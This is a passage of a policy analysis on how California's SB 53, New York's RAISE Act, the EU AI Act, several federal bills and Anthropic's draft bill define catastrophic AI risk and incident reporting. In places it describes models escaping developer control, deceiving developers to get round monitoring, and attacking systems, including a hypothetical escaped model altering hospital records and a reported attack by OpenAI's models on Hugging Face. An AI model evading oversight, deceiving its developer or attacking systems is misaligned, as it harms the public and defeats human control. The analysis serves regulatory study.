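| The developer's activity | Developing, storing, using or deploying the model | Something unconnected with the developer's model |
| Material contribution | The model gives significant help, even if people do most of the work | Incidental help |
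| Size | At least 51 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Exactly 50 people, or any number of minor injuries |
| Single incident | One attack or accident | Many separate harms with the same total |
| Listed pathway | One of three kinds of conduct by the model | Any other route to the same harm |

The three pathways are:

- **Weapons:** the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
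- **Unsupervised crime:** without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- **Loss of control:** the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm, and any fall in share value.

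The first element is the most open to dispute, because neither "foreseeable" nor "material" is tied to a specific probability. Two developers could disagree about whether the 0.225 percent yearly risk remaining in the worked biological attack example is material.

The second element extends the law to models that are never released to the public. "Use" includes a company's own use, and "storage" matters because someone might steal the weights. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

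The pathway for unsupervised crime has a large gap for attacks that people direct. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack that does $3 billion in damage to hospitals, three times the minimum, the attack probably does not qualify because people supervised the model throughout. It would qualify if the criminals gave the model a goal and left it to work alone. The weapons pathway has no such condition, so the risk of a biological attack counts even if a person directs every step.

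The exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source "other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot argue that its model adds no danger because a rival's model already gives the same help. This keeps the baseline for comparison from shifting as other models are released.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, tests whether its models reach them, and responds if they do. The law does not prohibit the developer from doing anything when a risk meets the legal definition. The state defines the size of the harm, but each company decides which abilities could lead to it and whether its own model has them, and no official classifies the model.

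The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can now sue a company that ignores its own test results and announces that its model does not meet the threshold, and the penalty can be up to $1 million. A company that sincerely misjudged ambiguous results would probably have a defence.

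### From 100 people to 50

The bill's threshold fell from more than 100 people in July 2025 to more than 50 in September, which broadened the definition. Most of the other changes to the definition in those two months narrowed it.

| Part of the bill | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial loss | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding share values |
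| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of model weights | The developer must always report it | The developer must report it if it leads to death or injury |
| Assessments of internal use | The developer publishes them | The developer sends confidential summaries to the state |

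The September analysis lists more than a dozen ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It does not list the lower casualty threshold, which widens the law. A chemical weapon attack that seriously injured 80 people would have fallen below the July threshold but would exceed the one California enacted.

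For other dangers, the narrower wording matters more than the lower number. Suppose a model runs an extortion campaign against 30 hospitals over three months and costs them $40 million each, a total of $1.2 billion. Under the July draft, that would have been a single "scheme". Under the final law, a lawyer could argue that it was 30 incidents of $40 million, each far below the minimum. The amendments made the law somewhat stricter about sudden attacks on people and considerably looser about long campaigns and attacks that people direct.

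Some summaries misstate the definition. The committee's synopsis refers to "more than 50 deaths", omitting serious injuries, and FPF gives the figure as 50 or more rather than more than 50. The difference between 50 and 51 people will rarely matter, but omitting serious injuries could, because they can greatly outnumber deaths in a chemical attack or bombing.

### Three invented cases

Strictly, the test applies to a risk before anything has happened, so the question in each case below is whether a developer that foresaw such an event would have to treat it as catastrophic.

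| Case | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|
| An attack injures 60 people | Yes, if a model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon and at least 51 of the injuries are serious | Pathway and size |
| A chatbot harms 500 people separately over a year | No | Single incident |
| A company's shares lose $2 billion in value after a cyberattack | No | Exclusion for share values |

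Suppose a model helps attackers make a nerve agent, and they release it in a railway station. If the agent seriously injures 45 people and mildly affects another 15, the attack falls below the casualty threshold. If it seriously injures all 60, the attack counts as catastrophic, provided that the model's help mattered and the attackers could not have found substantially the same instructions in a public source.

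If the attackers use an ordinary bomb and the model's help is just as good, the event fits none of the listed pathways, even if the bomb injures 600 people. A conventional explosive is not a CBRN weapon, people carry out the attack, and nobody loses control of the model.

Suppose the chatbot, much like the hypothetical model A, gives bad medical advice that harms five hundred people over a year. That is about ten times the legal threshold, but no single incident comes near it. Bad medical advice also isn't one of the listed pathways. Other laws, such as those on defective products, might still apply.

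The case is harder if a model escapes its developer's control and spends a year altering patients' records at different hospitals, seriously harming 500 people. The escape would supply the required pathway, but a court would still have to decide whether one escape followed by hundreds of separate harms is a single incident. The developer's duty to plan for the escape could depend on the answer.

Suppose a model acting alone attacks a company's computers, and the company's shares lose $2 billion in value as investors sell. That loss does not count towards the legal threshold for a catastrophe. If the attack also destroys $900 million of property, the total is $900 million, which is too little to qualify. With $1.1 billion of property destroyed, the attack qualifies whatever happens to the share price. The exclusion makes some sense because share prices also reflect fear and rumour, and they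 can recover within days.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill set the threshold for "critical harm" at the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". FPF reports maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

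The New York bill also had a stricter causal test than California's SB 53. As FPF describes it, the developer's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of that conduct. The bill also had a condition about whether the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. SB 53 has none of these conditions. The word "probable" matters when a criminal uses the model to harm people, because the developer could argue that a murder was possible but never probable.

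New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended version uses California's threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, drops the ban on unreasonably risky models, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 also inspired the framework in Illinois, where the relevant law is SB 315.

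The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

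The Act uses a computing threshold instead of a casualty figure. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's cut-off. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, but the burden of argument falls on the developer even if no one has identified a particular danger. The European Commission can also designate smaller models using other criteria, such as the number of business users.

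The EU's code of practice for these developers names four risks that they must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. None of California's pathways corresponds to manipulation. An AI campaign that distorts a national election without killing anyone or destroying property could therefore be a systemic risk in Europe but not a catastrophic risk in California.

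The EU AI Act also covers the chatbot that harms 500 people somewhat better. A developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which include the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health, so the developer might have to report many of the 500 cases individually. It is less clear whether the cases together amount to a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the most capable models, and weaker models give bad medical advice too.

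### A floor for reporting and a floor for a ban

SB 53 uses a minimum level of harm to determine what a company has to assess and disclose, while SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill used one to help determine which models a company could not release at all.

Lawmakers can reasonably require a report when they cannot rule out that a model exceeds the floor, and still want better evidence before they forbid its release. Suppose 20 models look as if they might exceed the floor, but only one does. A reporting law would produce 19 unnecessary reports, which would take some staff time and give officials useful practice. A ban would remove 19 harmless products from the market along with the dangerous one.

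A high casualty threshold does more harm in a law that authorizes bans than in one that requires developers to plan and report, unless another law lets the government intervene. SB 53 does not require a developer to plan for the danger that its model could help someone kill 40 people at a time, and officials may hear less about that danger as a result. If a law let the government stop a model only above 50 casualties, officials could know all about the same danger and still be unable to act.

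The state laws need yet another trigger, for events that have already happened. California requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to, changes or steals the weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

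Only the fourth item can apply before anyone is hurt. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so under these rules it would be reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI as that item describes. This is a weakness in a law meant to produce evidence, because near misses are the main evidence about disasters that have not occurred. Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

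### The federal bills

The incidents of summer 2026 prompted much stronger proposals in Congress. On 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders asking for, at a minimum, binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The groups wanted outsiders to examine models before companies used them internally, as well as before release.

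By early December, three bills were under consideration. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares the bills with Anthropic's draft. Its last column is partly inferred from how each proposal works.

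| Proposal | Who tests models | What permits a block | Who decides | Who has to prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | The model is dangerous, though no binding federal standard defines this | The government | Probably the government |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model fails government standards, seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger | The Commerce Secretary | The developer for the standards; the government for an emergency order |
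| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The model has no approval | The government, as licensor | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, on the government's application | The government |

**The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version, which she has since revised. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to continuously assess whether their precautions achieved "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation.

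*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four triggers for reporting an incident in the July version of the bill require no harm, whereas in California only one does. Developers would have 72 hours to report. The bill would also create a public register of large developers and have Congress's auditors check every year whether the verification organisations remained independent of the companies they assess. The essay complained that although the bill would let officials see a great deal, the government could still act only on large events.

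The revised version adds a power to block models. Without binding standards, an official using that power would have to argue that the particular model was too dangerous, because a failed test would not be enough. This makes it easier to respond to new kinds of danger, but also easier for a company to contest the decision.

**The SAFE AI Act** comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government staff working inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment, so a company could not avoid the rules by using a model only internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and a developer would be liable for unintended actions its models took against other people.

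*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A model that might help with an attack some years from now might not meet this demanding test. The ordinary power to block a release matters more for such a model, because the Commerce Secretary could use it if the model merely seemed unacceptably dangerous.

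The draft SAFE AI Act also covers automated AI research, a danger that is hard to connect with a threshold of 50 deaths in one incident. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research.

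The main weakness is that most measures other than the emergency power, which would start almost immediately, would not take effect for 18 months. A company that releases a new model every three months would release six in that time.

**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. If officials could not tell whether a model was past a dangerous threshold, they could withhold approval until the developer produced better evidence, as regulators can with a new medicine. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Approval before release would not, by itself, restrain a company that used a dangerous model only internally.

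### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reports that the draft sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people facing death or serious injury, or $1 billion in damage. California uses essentially the same figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the draft would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

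The department could not do so alone. According to The Next Web's report on the backlash, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, so it conflicted with at least one demand in the September letter, that states remain free to go further.

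The word "imminent" may restrict the government more than the numerical floor does. In the worked example of a biological attack, a model without safeguards adds about a 4.5 percent chance per year of an attack 100 times the size of the floor. But at that rate the average wait is about 22 years, so a judge might well decide that no attack was imminent.

The burden of proof creates a similar problem. When developers added safeguards in 2025, they mostly said they could not rule out a danger. If the government could show no more than that, it could refuse a licence under the MONITOR Act but would probably lose in court under Anthropic's draft. Officials would also depend heavily on the company for evidence, since it knows the model best and may have chosen the evaluators.

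One argument for involving a court is that an order to withdraw a model can cost a company a great deal of money, and an official might issue one to punish a critic or help a competitor. Anthropic had recently received a withdrawal order, in June 2026. A judge could protect companies from abuse even if the law required only a substantial risk rather than an imminent one.

Anthropic reportedly replied that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That would address one of the objections but leave the imminence test and the unlicensed evaluators unchanged.

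### A common hazard scale

All these definitions divide risks into those above a threshold and those below it. In November 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, instead proposed a graded scale in a short paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Targeted News Service carried his announcement of 17 November.

Kelly wants federal agencies to define a set of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would do the work together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would then check that a model's safeguards matched its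 level while it was still under development.

Kelly's plan has two precedents: the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic also drew on biosafety levels when it wrote its AI Safety Levels in 2023, but it could revise those itself. Under Kelly's plan, the government would set one scale for every company.

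With a scale instead of a single floor, officials could assign a model that might help someone kill 40 people to a level with moderate safeguards, rather than leaving it outside the rules altogether. They would also face less pressure over each decision, because moving a model up one level would burden its developer less than a ban.

The Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities would be difficult to adapt to AI models. They depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds and what would happen if that material escaped with no protections in place. Inspectors can measure the material and physicists can calculate the dose, but nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI model. Training compute is a poor substitute, and the agencies would have to rely on the same ambiguous tests of dangerous abilities that developers use.

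Biosafety levels may be the closer precedent, since they rely on expert judgement about how infectious an organism is, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. But organisms usually change slowly, and laboratories have decades of experience with many of them. A new AI model may be on the market for only a few months, and its abilities can grow after release as people find better tools for it. Kelly's paper does not set a rule for classifying a model when the tests are inconclusive, so the agencies would have to decide.
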